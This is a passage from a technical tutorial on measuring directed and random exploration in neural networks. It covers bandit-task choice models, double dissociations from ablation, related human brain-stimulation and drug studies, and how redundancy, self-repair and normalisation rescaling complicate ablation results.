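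Rentschler and Roberts then tested that version many times on the same bandit, each time starting from a different record of random pulls. Its choices varied widely at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They suggest that the network produces something like a random draw from the possible rewards of each arm, using the details of the record in place of a random number generator. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and say its mechanism is not theoretically established.

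The falling entropy is weak evidence for this idea, because a greedy player with no internal sampling would show the same pattern. Suppose one arm pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and the player always picks the arm with the better record. After one pull of each, it picks the worse arm in 31% of the cases where the records differ. After 25 pulls of each, that falls to about 6%. Across many records, the player seems to become less random, although it follows the same deterministic rule throughout.

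A better test would keep every arm's number of pulls and total payout the same and change only the order of the pulls. A player that only compares averages would never change its choice, while a pseudo-random player would change it often, especially when it has seen little evidence. If the last few payouts predict the changes, the player is more likely giving too much weight to recent results.

Rentschler and Roberts use the term "ablations" for changes to the training conditions. When they cut the model's memory to 32 tokens, its reward fell to about that of random play. This shows that the strategy depends on remembering past results, but it doesn't identify which components turn those results into apparently random choices.

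### When changed entropy means changed exploration

Entropy alone can't show whether exploration has changed, because the same intervention may raise entropy in one game and lower it in another. The following table shows this for the example agent, whose bonus and noise are both 4. Machine A is the less familiar one in both games. The machines have paid equally in one game, and B has paid 8 points more in the other.

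| Change to the agent | Entropy with equal payouts | Entropy with B 8 points ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Noise doubled | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Value gain halved | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Bonus removed | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Bonus doubled | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Removing the information bonus has the same effect on average entropy as doubling the bonus. Halving the value gain only makes the agent less sensitive to payouts, but it raises average entropy almost as much as doubling the noise does.

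The experimenter should therefore only conclude that decision noise has changed if sensitivity to points and sensitivity to information have changed by the same proportion, the model can still read the rewards, and the sampler's settings have stayed the same throughout.

An entropy neuron could meet all these conditions and still have little to do with exploration. If it lowers the model's confidence in all its outputs, including sums and factual answers, then variable bandit choices are just one result. The case for calling its effect exploration would be stronger if it made choices more variable when exploring is more useful.

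The experimenter can test this by comparing games with one and six choices left. Suppose the log-odds change by 0.25 per point of payout in one-choice games and by 0.125 in six-choice games. The experimenter then holds the neuron's activity at its average over both kinds of game. If both slopes become about 0.17, the neuron was responsible for the extra randomness in six-choice games. If they become 0.30 and 0.15, choices are less random in both kinds of game, but the six-choice slope is still half the one-choice slope, so the response to the number of choices left comes from somewhere else.

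## Double dissociation of directed and random exploration

If ablating a component lowers a model's information bonus but doesn't change its decision noise, the two may still depend on the same machinery, because the bonus may be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists studying people with brain injuries had the same problem, and they learned to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation. For exploration, ablating one component should lower the bonus without changing the noise, and ablating another should change the noise without changing the bonus.

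### What the second ablation adds

The bonus and low decision noise might both depend on one shared resource, such as how precisely the network stores the record of pulls. If the bonus needs at least 80% of that resource and low noise needs only 40%, an ablation that leaves 60% would abolish the bonus without increasing decision noise, even though no part of the network is devoted to the bonus. This is a realistic worry because a player has to keep track of the information it has about each option to give a bonus, whereas almost any disturbance can make choices noisier.

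The reverse pattern excludes this explanation. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of the shared resource that the two ablations leave, and let $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$ be how well the network performs the two functions with an amount $r$. A double dissociation requires

$$f_1(r_A) < f_1(r_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2(r_A) > f_2(r_B)$$

If more of the resource never makes performance worse, the first inequality requires $r_A < r_B$ and the second requires $r_A > r_B$. These can't both be true, so the two ablations must have affected at least two different things.

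This argument has three premises, and each can fail. First, both ablations must act on the same network, tested on the same games, because otherwise $f_1$ and $f_2$ may differ between the ablations. Second, each measure must follow only one function, which is hard to ensure for exploration. Third, more of the resource must never make a function worse. *How Do You Act?* (2020) reports that ablating some units of trained agents improved their performance on control tasks such as swinging up a pole, possibly because those units had been competing with others. If moderate damage makes a function worse and heavier damage makes it better again, one resource could produce both patterns.

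Each inequality compares the two ablations on one function, so the experimenter doesn't need to measure the bonus and the noise on a common scale, and neither ablation has to leave the other function fully intact.

### Testing the difference between effects

An ablation can have a significant effect on the bonus and a non-significant effect on the noise without affecting one more than the other. Suppose it lowers the bonus by 2.0 points and raises the noise by 1.2 points, each with a standard error of 0.8. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13). If the errors are independent, the two effects differ in size by 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.13, which gives p = 0.48. The experimenter therefore has no good evidence that the ablation is selective.

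Tomov and colleagues scanned people's brains during a bandit task and looked for activity that followed relative uncertainty, which drives directed exploration, or total uncertainty, which drives random exploration. Activity in a region at the front of the right prefrontal cortex followed relative uncertainty (p = 0.003) but not total uncertainty (p = 0.58), and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.006). Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back, followed total uncertainty (p = 0.002) but not relative uncertainty (p = 0.48). These two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.09), so only the first region was clearly selective.

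With two ablations, researchers often test the interaction. If $d_{A1}$ is the harm that ablation A does to function 1, and so on, the interaction is

$$I = (d_{A1} - d_{A2}) - (d_{B1} - d_{B2}) = (d_{A1} - d_{B1}) + (d_{B2} - d_{A2})$$

The right-hand side is the sum of two comparisons, one for each inequality, and it can be positive even when one of them is negative. If A harms the bonus by 5 points and the noise by 2, and B harms each by 1, the interaction is 4 − 1 = 3. But A does more harm than B to both, and one shared resource could explain these results. The experimenter should therefore test each comparison separately and claim a double dissociation only if both are positive. Because the claim requires both, each can be tested at 0.05 without correcting for multiple tests.

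A claim that an ablation spared a function needs its own evidence, because a non-significant change may only reflect an imprecise measurement. The experimenter can decide beforehand what change would be too small to matter, say anything under 1 point in either direction, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change falls within that range.

### The dissociation in the choice model

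The example agent from the earlier sections has a bonus β of 4 and a noise τ of 4. One ablation removes the bonus, and another doubles τ by removing a component that keeps noise down. The table gives the slopes from a regression on the agent's log-odds and the parameters they imply when the value gain is fixed at 1.

| Component ablated | Value slope, per point | Information slope | Fitted β | Fitted τ |
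|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Source of the bonus | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Component that sets the noise | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

The second ablation halves the slopes for both information and payouts. The double dissociation appears only in the fitted parameters, because dividing one slope by the other cancels τ.

Equal losses of sensitivity to payouts and to information would give the same slopes as doubled noise, so the experimenter still has to check that the ablated model can read the rewards. Knowing where the component acts also helps. An entropy neuron, for example, acts after the network has combined payouts with information, so a change in noise is a simpler explanation than two equal losses.

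### What stimulation and drugs did to people

Neuroscientists have come closest to separating the two kinds of exploration by intervention. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used a magnetic coil to dampen activity in the right frontopolar cortex, roughly the front region in Tomov and colleagues' imaging study. Each participant played the Horizon Task twice, at least five days apart, once after 40 seconds of stimulation to this region and once after the same stimulation to the top of the head as a control.

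Among the 25 people with complete data, frontopolar stimulation reduced the rise in information seeking from one-choice to six-choice games (p = 0.036). In the fitted model, the information bonus in six-choice games was about 4.8 points lower, and decision noise hardly changed. The model also estimated what people expected from an unknown machine, because a change in that expectation can look like a change in the bonus. The bonus in six-choice games fell regardless of which way the expectation moved.

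This is a single dissociation, and it is the result to expect if directed exploration is simply harder than random exploration. Zajkowski and colleagues describe directed exploration as the more complex computation. They also tested the effect of stimulation on each measure separately (p = 0.28 for random exploration) and did not report a test of whether the two effects differed. Magnetic stimulation is also imprecise and may have affected neighbouring or connected regions.

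The other half of the double dissociation would be an intervention that changes random exploration but not directed exploration. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, found something similar with a drug. They gave each of 60 people either 40 mg of propranolol (which blocks some noradrenaline receptors), 400 mg of amisulpride (which blocks some dopamine receptors), or a placebo. The participants then saw up to three apples from each of three trees, which bore apples of different sizes, and chose among the trees.

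The choice model in this study included what the researchers call value-free random exploration. With probability ε, the player ignores everything it knows and picks any of the three trees with equal probability:

$$P(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{model}}(k) + \frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

Propranolol lowered ε by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with placebo. People who took it also chose the obviously bad tree less often and made the same choice more often when a game was repeated. Amisulpride had no detectable effect on ε (p = 0.80), and neither drug detectably changed the bonus for novel trees.

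Neither measure is quite right for the first half. If ε is 0.1, a tree gets at least 3.3% of the choices however bad it is. With decision noise, by contrast, the example agent picks an option worth 80 points less in fewer than 1 in 10,000 games, even with τ at 8. The novelty bonus is also narrower than an information bonus, since it applied only to trees from which people had seen no apples. Dubois and colleagues therefore showed that a drug can reduce one kind of random choice without detectably changing novelty seeking, but this doesn't establish that the drug spares β.

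In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) tested 31 men in three sessions, each a week apart. Each man took 150 mg of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, in one session, 2 mg of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, in another, and a placebo in the third. In each session, the men chose among four arms whose payouts drifted. On L-dopa, they made directed exploratory choices in 2.8 percentage points fewer trials than on placebo (p < 0.001), while the share of random exploratory choices did not change significantly (p = 0.58). The fitted bonus for uncertain arms also fell.

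Chakroun and colleagues had instead expected L-dopa to increase both kinds of exploration and haloperidol to reduce both. Haloperidol had no measurable effect, possibly because it can also increase dopamine release by acting on a different set of receptors, which makes its net effect uncertain. An ablation in a network is easier to interpret in this respect, because the experimenter knows exactly what it removed.

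### Genes linked to both kinds of exploration

A genetic study complicates the idea that dopamine serves only directed exploration. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, analysed 116 participants who had published their own genetic data. The participants chose between two arms, each labelled as safe (fixed payout) or risky (variable payout). A preference for the risky arm over the safe one indicated directed exploration. A weaker response to payouts when both arms were risky than when both were safe indicated random exploration.

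People with a variant of the COMT gene associated with more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex more strongly preferred the uncertain arm. Their choices were also more random, whichever arms they faced. In people with a variant of the DARPP-32 gene associated with more dopamine transmission in the striatum, randomness depended more strongly on total uncertainty, and the preference for the uncertain arm was weaker.

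The second effect of DARPP-32 disappeared (p = 0.56) when Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras used uncertainties calculated from each person's record instead of the arms' labels. That left COMT linked to directed exploration and DARPP-32 to random exploration. But COMT was still linked to overall randomness, which is closer to τ than the response to total uncertainty is, so the results don't show a clear double dissociation. The study is also correlational, and people with different variants may differ in other ways.

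### When the two halves come from different studies

It is tempting to combine the frontopolar result with the propranolol result and call them a double dissociation. The studies measured different things, however.

| Study | Task | Measure of directed exploration | Measure of random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zajkowski and colleagues | Two machines, with four dictated pulls | Bonus for the machine with fewer pulls | Decision noise |
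| Dubois and colleagues | Three trees, with up to three apples shown from each | Bonus for a tree with no apples shown | Share of choices that ignore all knowledge |
| Chakroun and colleagues | Four arms with drifting payouts, played freely | Bonus that grows with an arm's uncertainty | Constant randomness in choice |
| Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras | Two arms labelled safe or risky | Preference for the more uncertain arm | Extra randomness when total uncertainty is higher |

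The argument against a shared resource fails if the two impairments are measured on different tasks. In one task, directed exploration might need 80% of the resource and random exploration 40%, and in another the reverse. Removing 40% of the resource would then impair only directed exploration in the first task and only random exploration in the second. Differences between the participants, or in the strength of the interventions, could have a similar effect.

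Tomov and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid this. Disrupting the frontopolar region should reduce the weight on relative uncertainty without changing the effect of total uncertainty, and disrupting the dorsolateral region should reduce the effect of total uncertainty without changing the weight on relative uncertainty. This would take several sessions and perhaps a large sample in people, but with a trained network the experimenter can apply each ablation to a separate copy and give both copies the same games.

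A common process may also influence both kinds of exploration. In 277 people who played the Horizon Task, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who showed more directed exploration also tended to show more random exploration (r = 0.29). They suggest that one exploratory drive may set the level of both, even if separate systems carry them out. Ablating a network component that played this role would change β and τ together, so finding one would not show that the rest of the mechanism is shared.

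### Double dissociations without modules

Even a well-executed double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has a separate module for each function. Some people with brain injuries read concrete words better than abstract ones, and others show the reverse. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged that inference with an artificial network that read words. The network had layers for spelling, meaning and pronunciation, but none for abstract or concrete words.

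Damage to the connections leading from the spelling layer mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections that helped the network settle on a word's meaning mainly impaired concrete ones. The two sets of connections had different functions, and abstract and concrete words depended on those functions to different degrees. Similarly, one component of a bandit model might store pull counts while another compares payouts, and β and τ might each depend on both components to different degrees. Ablating each component separately could then produce a double dissociation even though neither is dedicated to one kind of exploration.

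Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections could impair either kind of word. This matters for ablation studies because an experimenter can try thousands of ablations. Suppose that, across 1,000 random ablations, the harm to the bonus minus the harm to the noise follows a bell curve. The most extreme ablation in each direction will be about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, so the experimenter can always pick a pair that looks like a double dissociation. Testing the pair on new games won't expose the problem, because the effects of these ablations are real. A better safeguard is to choose the components for a reason other than their effects on β and τ, or to search equally hard among random ablations and see how strong a dissociation the best pair shows.

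*Double dissociation* also has defenders. Some researchers lesioned small networks trained on two tasks and concluded that valid double dissociations do not arise in networks whose processing is fully distributed. On this view, Plaut's network already had some division of labour built into its layers. But failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one, and small networks may behave differently from large ones. *Commentary on Thomas* describes similar single-system explanations for why some people lose regular past tenses and others lose irregular ones.

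Chater, a psychologist who has worked on lesioned networks, takes a position between the two that seems right for ablation studies. He argues that we can't generally infer modules from a double dissociation, but that even a single dissociation is informative if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. For example, a theory of a bandit agent might hold that a single uncertainty signal produces both the bonus and the extra noise when many choices remain. If the theory predicts that both must change together, an ablation that removed only the bonus would count against it, even if no one had found an ablation that removed only the extra noise.

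### Translation heads and language heads

Researchers have found partial double dissociations in language models for functions other than exploration. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) divided translation into two functions, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning, and used activation patching to look for the attention heads behind each. The clean prompts contained five example translations. One corrupted version replaced these with correct translations into various other languages, and the other replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language.

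The two searches found mostly different heads. In Gemma-3-12B, 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either function were in the top 5% for both. About 23% of each top-5% list therefore appeared on the other, more than the roughly 5% expected by chance for lists of that size.

Lasnier and colleagues then zeroed 1% of the heads at a time. When the model translated from English, zeroing the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence, and its translation scores collapsed. Zeroing the translation heads lowered the scores more gradually, and the model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly. When the model translated into English, zeroing the translation heads did more damage than zeroing the language heads, and the model kept writing in English in both cases. Zeroing random heads did much less harm.

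The translation-head ablation gives a good single dissociation, since the model translated badly but still wrote in English. However, English seems to be the model's default language, so this test could hardly have revealed a loss in the ability to choose a language. The reverse dissociation is less clear. Ablating the language heads ruined the choice of language, but the translation scores compare the output with a reference in the target language, so they would fall even if the model had preserved the meaning in the wrong language. Separating the two functions would require a score for meaning alone, just as a bandit task requires separating β from the information slope.

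### Subspaces where single neurons look mixed

Two functions may also be separable when no neuron or head specialises in either. Imagine two units with activities $b + n$ and $b - n$, where $b$ carries the information bonus and $n$ sets the noise. Zeroing either unit disturbs both functions, but subtracting their average from each removes $b$ and leaves $n$ and $-n$. The functions occupy separate directions, or subspaces, that do not line up with the units.

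Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this idea on recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks. They compared two of the tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained a matrix to convert the network's activity into three blocks of numbers, one sufficient for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. To ablate a task's block, they set it to zero at every time step and converted the result back into unit activity.

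They summarised the results with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max(0,\; s - c)$$

Removing a task's own block should lower accuracy on that task, and $s$ is the smaller of the two intended drops. Removing the other task's block may also lower it, and $c$ is the larger of the two collateral drops. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the collateral drops are 10 and 5, the index $s - c$ is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Because $s$ is the smaller intended drop, a large drop on one task can't make up for a small drop on the other.

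In networks with tanh units, ablating groups of units gave an index of 0.00, and searching for a better grouping raised it only to 0.08. Allowing the matrix to rotate the activity raised the index to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus units, ablating groups of units already gave 0.59, so the right level of description depends on the network.

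The example agent's score on the same index depends on the measure used. If each change is expressed as a share of the intact value, the agent scores 1 on the fitted parameters, because each ablation changes the parameter it targets by 100% and leaves the other unchanged. It scores 0 on the slopes, because the ablation that doubles the noise lowers both slopes by 50%.

The tanh result is encouraging for exploration, but Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common, and an input told the network which task to do. In exploration, the bonus and the noise affect the same choice at the same moment, so they may be harder to separate. Training the matrix is also effectively a search over a very large number of possible ablations, so held-out data and comparison searches are especially important. The researchers also found separable subspaces for content and style in vision models,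 and for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested these by checking whether similar images or sentences had similar activity in each subspace, but didn't ablate the subspaces and measure the models' behaviour.

### The experiment that exploration lacks

Nobody appears to have ablated two components of one trained model and shown that one controls the information bonus and the other the decision noise. *How Do You Act?* ablated units in trained agents but measured the agents' task performance, not their exploration. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports uncertainty-driven exploration in recurrent agents that forage in a simulated world, and its environment records both their behaviour and internal activity. These agents could be a later test case, but free foraging makes it hard to separate reward from information.

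A better first subject would be a small network known to show both kinds of exploration. A network trained only to earn rewards might develop a bonus but no adjustable noise, or neither. The experimenter could instead train networks to reproduce the choice probabilities of a simulated player in the Horizon Task, with β at 1 and τ at 2 in one-choice games and both at 4 in six-choice games. This training sets the networks' behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, so they may or may not use separate components for the two kinds of exploration. If the method works on these networks, the experimenter could then try it on networks trained on reward.

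To find candidate components for the bonus, the experimenter would patch between records that differ only in which machine is less familiar. To find candidates for the noise, they would patch between one-choice and six-choice games in which both machines have been pulled equally often, and look for components that change the value slope. Candidates found this way might still influence both parameters, so the experimenter would ablate them to check. The two ablations should disturb the network's activity by similar amounts, and all measurements should come from new games with dictated pulls.

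The experimenter would then fit β and τ under each ablation and make the two comparisons separately. For the example agent, β is 4 points higher without the noise component than without the bonus component, and τ is also 4 points higher. Both differences should be reliably positive across at least ten networks trained from different random seeds.

Showing that the second ablation spares the bonus will take more data than showing that the first spares the noise. The fitted bonus is the information slope divided by the value slope, and doubling the noise halves the value slope. An error of 0.05 in the information slope then shifts the estimated bonus by 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 in the intact agent.

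Ablating the noise component might also make choices less noisy, as ablating some entropy neurons does. A fall in τ from 4 to 3 with β unchanged would be hard to attribute to general damage, but it wouldn't satisfy the inequalities, because the network without its bonus would then be worse on one measure and no better on the other. The experimenter should then also increase the component's activity. If τ rises to 8 while β stays at 4, the pattern is complete.

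Partial ablations would strengthen the test. If both parameters depend on one shared resource, the (β, τ) pairs from all ablations, at every strength, should fall along a single curve, with β falling or staying level as τ rises. If they have separate sources, weakening the bonus component would move β from 4 to 2 to 0 while τ stays at 4, and weakening the noise component would move τ from 4 to 6 to 8 while β stays at 4. No single curve of that kind passes through both sets of points. To address Plaut's objection, the experimenter would run the same analysis on the best pair from an equally thorough search of random ablations.

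If no pair of heads or units gives this result, the experimenter can repeat the search with subspaces. A single component might also adjust both parameters according to the number of choices left. Ablating it might make the network play six-choice games with β at 1 and τ at 2, as though only one choice remained. This would look like a failure to dissociate the two kinds of exploration, although ablating later components could still separate them.

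## Redundancy, self-repair and opposing components

The effect of ablating a component may not equal its share of the behaviour. A head whose removal lowers the information bonus from 4 points to 3 would supply a quarter of it if the model simply added up its heads' contributions and no other component reacted to the loss. But a second head may supply the same signal, later components may make up for the missing one, or a head may have been reducing the bonus. An important head can therefore show no effect when the experimenter ablates it alone.

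### Two heads behind one bonus

Suppose ablating heads A and B together removes the example agent's bonus of 4 points. The heads could produce this bonus in at least three ways.

| How the heads work | Both active | Only A active | Only B active | Neither active | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Both heads are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Each head adds 2 points | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

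If either head alone can produce the full 4-point bonus, ablating just one of them doesn't reduce it. If both heads are needed, ablating either one removes all 4 points, so the shares attributed to the two heads add up to 8 points, twice the actual bonus. Single ablations measure each head's share correctly only when the heads' contributions are additive.

The interaction term measures how far the heads depart from adding:

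$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(A)$ is the bonus with only A active, $v(AB)$ the bonus with both active, and $v(\varnothing)$ the bonus with neither.

Another common summary is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It starts with every head ablated, restores the heads one at a time, and averages what each head adds over all possible orders. For $m$ heads, the value of head $k$ is

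$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(P_k^{\pi}\cup\{k\}) - v(P_k^{\pi})\,\big]$$

where $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of heads restored before $k$ in order $\pi$. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the same formula to divide credit among attention heads in a trained classifier.

If either head is enough, A adds 4 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. These contributions are swapped if both heads are needed, so A's average is 2 in both cases. Both heads have a Shapley value of 2 in every row of the table, although ablating one of them lowers the bonus by 0, 4 or 2 points, depending on the row. The experimenter should therefore report all four bonuses, so that a reader can calculate both the Shapley values and the effects of ablating each head.

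The signs and labels of interactions also need careful interpretation. Some papers calculate the interaction from the damage that each ablation does, which reverses the sign. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, and found that ablating both did 24% less damage than the sum of the separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy, but the same pattern can occur when both components are needed, because ablating the first leaves no effect for the second ablation to remove.

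The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose two heads each add a 2-point bonus to the informative option, and the agent's decision noise is 1. When the options have equal value, the agent picks the informative one 98% of the time with both heads, 88% with one and 50% with neither. The interaction measured in probabilities is −0.28, which looks like redundancy even though the contributions add exactly in points. Measuring the bonus in points or log-odds avoids this.

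A head can also be redundant with one head and cooperative with another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scored all 45 pairs among ten heads from GPT-2 small's recipient task, with positive scores for cooperation and negative scores for redundancy. The same induction head belonged to both the most cooperative pair (0.193) and the most redundant pair (−0.226).

### Heads that work against the bonus

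Now suppose A adds 6 points to the bonus and B subtracts 2. Ablating B raises the bonus from 4 to 6, which shows that B suppresses the bonus. It doesn't show that the ablation released a hidden drive to explore, because A was already adding 6 points and B's subtraction was part of how the intact model made its choices. If B suppresses the bonus more when only one choice is left, it may help the model match its exploration to the horizon.

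Some heads suppress more than one kind of preference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whichever token the model currently favours. Suppose a similar head cancels a third of the agent's preference, whether that preference comes from payouts or from information. Removing the head would raise the slope for payouts from 0.25 to 0.375 and the slope for information from 1 to 1.5. The fitted bonus would stay at 4 points, while the decision noise would fall from 4 to about 2.7. The head would therefore look like a source of decision noise, which accurately describes its effect on the agent's choices.

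A suppressor can also depend on the head it opposes. If B cancels a third of whatever A adds, B has nothing to cancel once A is gone. Ablating A therefore lowers the bonus from 4 to 0, even though A was contributing 6.

### The Hydra effect and its follow-up

Self-repair occurs when later components reduce the damage from an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a seven-billion-parameter language model that completed facts, such as which sport a named person plays. They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer with the total effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less harm than losing the direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer.

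In the main example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some late neuron layers had been making the answer less likely, and this effect weakened after the ablation. The developers had not used dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, so there was no obvious reason for the model to learn to cope with missing parts.

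In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. In some cases it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

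Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms behind self-repair. The first is a small set of late neurons that normally erase part of what earlier heads write, and stop erasing it when ablation removes a head's output. Which neurons do this depends on the prompt. The second is the final normalisation, which rescales all the logits. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to it.

### Repair without a reaction to damage

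Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair usually doesn't mean the model detects a loss and responds to it, as the word "repair" suggests. They had four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They turned this signal down in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later component contributed at every step.

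A component that switches on after damage should stay level and then jump. A component with a fixed response to the signal should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it takes its value from the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma$ is the component's response to the signal, and "own" is what the component contributes by other routes. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later components. It was negative in 52 of those 68, so these components opposed the signal even in the intact model. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well.

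This matches the suppressor that cancels a third of A's output, whose contribution to the bonus is $-2\lambda$. A backup head can fit the same line. If B adds 4 points by its own route and opposes A by 4, it contributes $4 - 4\lambda$, which is zero in the intact model and 4 points once A's signal is gone. Ablating A alone does not reduce the bonus whether or not the model reacts to damage, so the dispute over that reaction matters less to an experimenter than it first seems.

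The straight lines are good evidence against sudden switching, at least for these components. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour words for truth or falsity, and the lines stay straight only while the signal is within its normal range. On GPT-2 small's recipient task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked self-repair as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one. Backup heads responded more strongly as more heads were removed, and the suppression of copied tokens weakened. By the tenth head, almost no suppression remained, so releasing it could provide little further repair. A bonus protected in this way might barely change over the first few ablations and then fall quickly. A late collapse usually points to general damage, but it can therefore also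 come from redundancy, which makes the tests of reward reading and arithmetic more important for telling the two apart.

### Rescaling that imitates less random exploration

Self-repair through the normalisation is a particular risk in work on exploration, because it changes the estimated decision noise. Rushing and Nanda give the change in a token's logit, when nothing but the final normalisation follows the ablated head, as

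$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$$

where $z$ is the original logit, $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and $s$ and $s'$ are the spread of the residual stream before and after the ablation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so $s/s'$ is above 1 and the remaining logits grow. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

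The log-odds between two machines follow the same formula. Suppose the experimenter ablates a group of heads that play no part in the choice, and the spread of the residual stream falls by a fifth. Every log-odds is then multiplied by 1.25. The agent picks the informative option 77.7% of the time at equal value, up from 73.1%, and picks the option worth 8 points less 7.6% of the time, down from 11.9%. Fitting the choice model gives a bonus of 4 and a noise of 3.2. An experimenter would expect the same result from removing a component devoted to random exploration.

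If the ablated group also contained the source of the bonus, the fitted bonus would be 0 and the fitted noise would be 3.2. The experimenter might then conclude that one component controls both kinds of exploration and stop looking for a double dissociation, even though the network could have shown one.

The effect of a single head is probably much smaller. A ratio of 1.02 would lower the fitted noise only from 4 to 3.9. The risk grows when the experimenter ablates many heads or uses zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The spread fell on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, possibly because they intervened on one or two neurons, which usually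 write less to the residual stream than a head does.

To check for rescaling, the experimenter can hold the final spread at its value in the intact model, as in the tests of entropy neurons. If the fitted noise returns to 4, the change came from the normalisation. That doesn't necessarily make it an artefact, because entropy neurons also act through the normalisation. But if ablating random heads that shrink the stream equally has the same effect on the noise, the effect isn't specific to the component.

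### Ablating heads in combination

Joint ablation is the most direct way to deal with redundancy. In GPT-2 small's recipient task, three heads normally write the recipient's name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

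Testing every combination of heads soon takes too many runs. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The conditional method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of these runs by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. The experimenter measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known set intact and once with it ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. With three known heads and 141 candidates, this takes 284 runs on each batch of prompts.

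The method ranked a documented backup head above another candidate 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. Using only the intact model gives worse results because a backup that does nothing in that model looks the same as a head that never matters.

As a control, Gong and colleagues replaced the three known heads with 16 other sets of three at similar depths, chosen so that ablating them did similar damage. The score then fell to about 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that matter more in any damaged model.

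For exploration, the known set could be heads that restore the bonus when patched into a one-choice game. The original score counts any change in the output probabilities, so it would also detect backups for reading payouts. A better measure would be how much each head's effect on the information slope grows. Larger joint ablations also do more general damage, so they need larger random sets for comparison.

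### Freezing later components

An experimenter can prevent most self-repair by holding later components at their outputs from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's direct effect is measured. For example, the suppressor that cancels a third of A's 6 points contributes −2 in the intact run. If the experimenter freezes it at that value and ablates A, the bonus falls from 4 to −2, a drop equal to A's full 6-point contribution. If B is instead a backup that is inactive in the intact model, freezing keeps it inactive, and ablating A lowers the bonus by the full 4 points.

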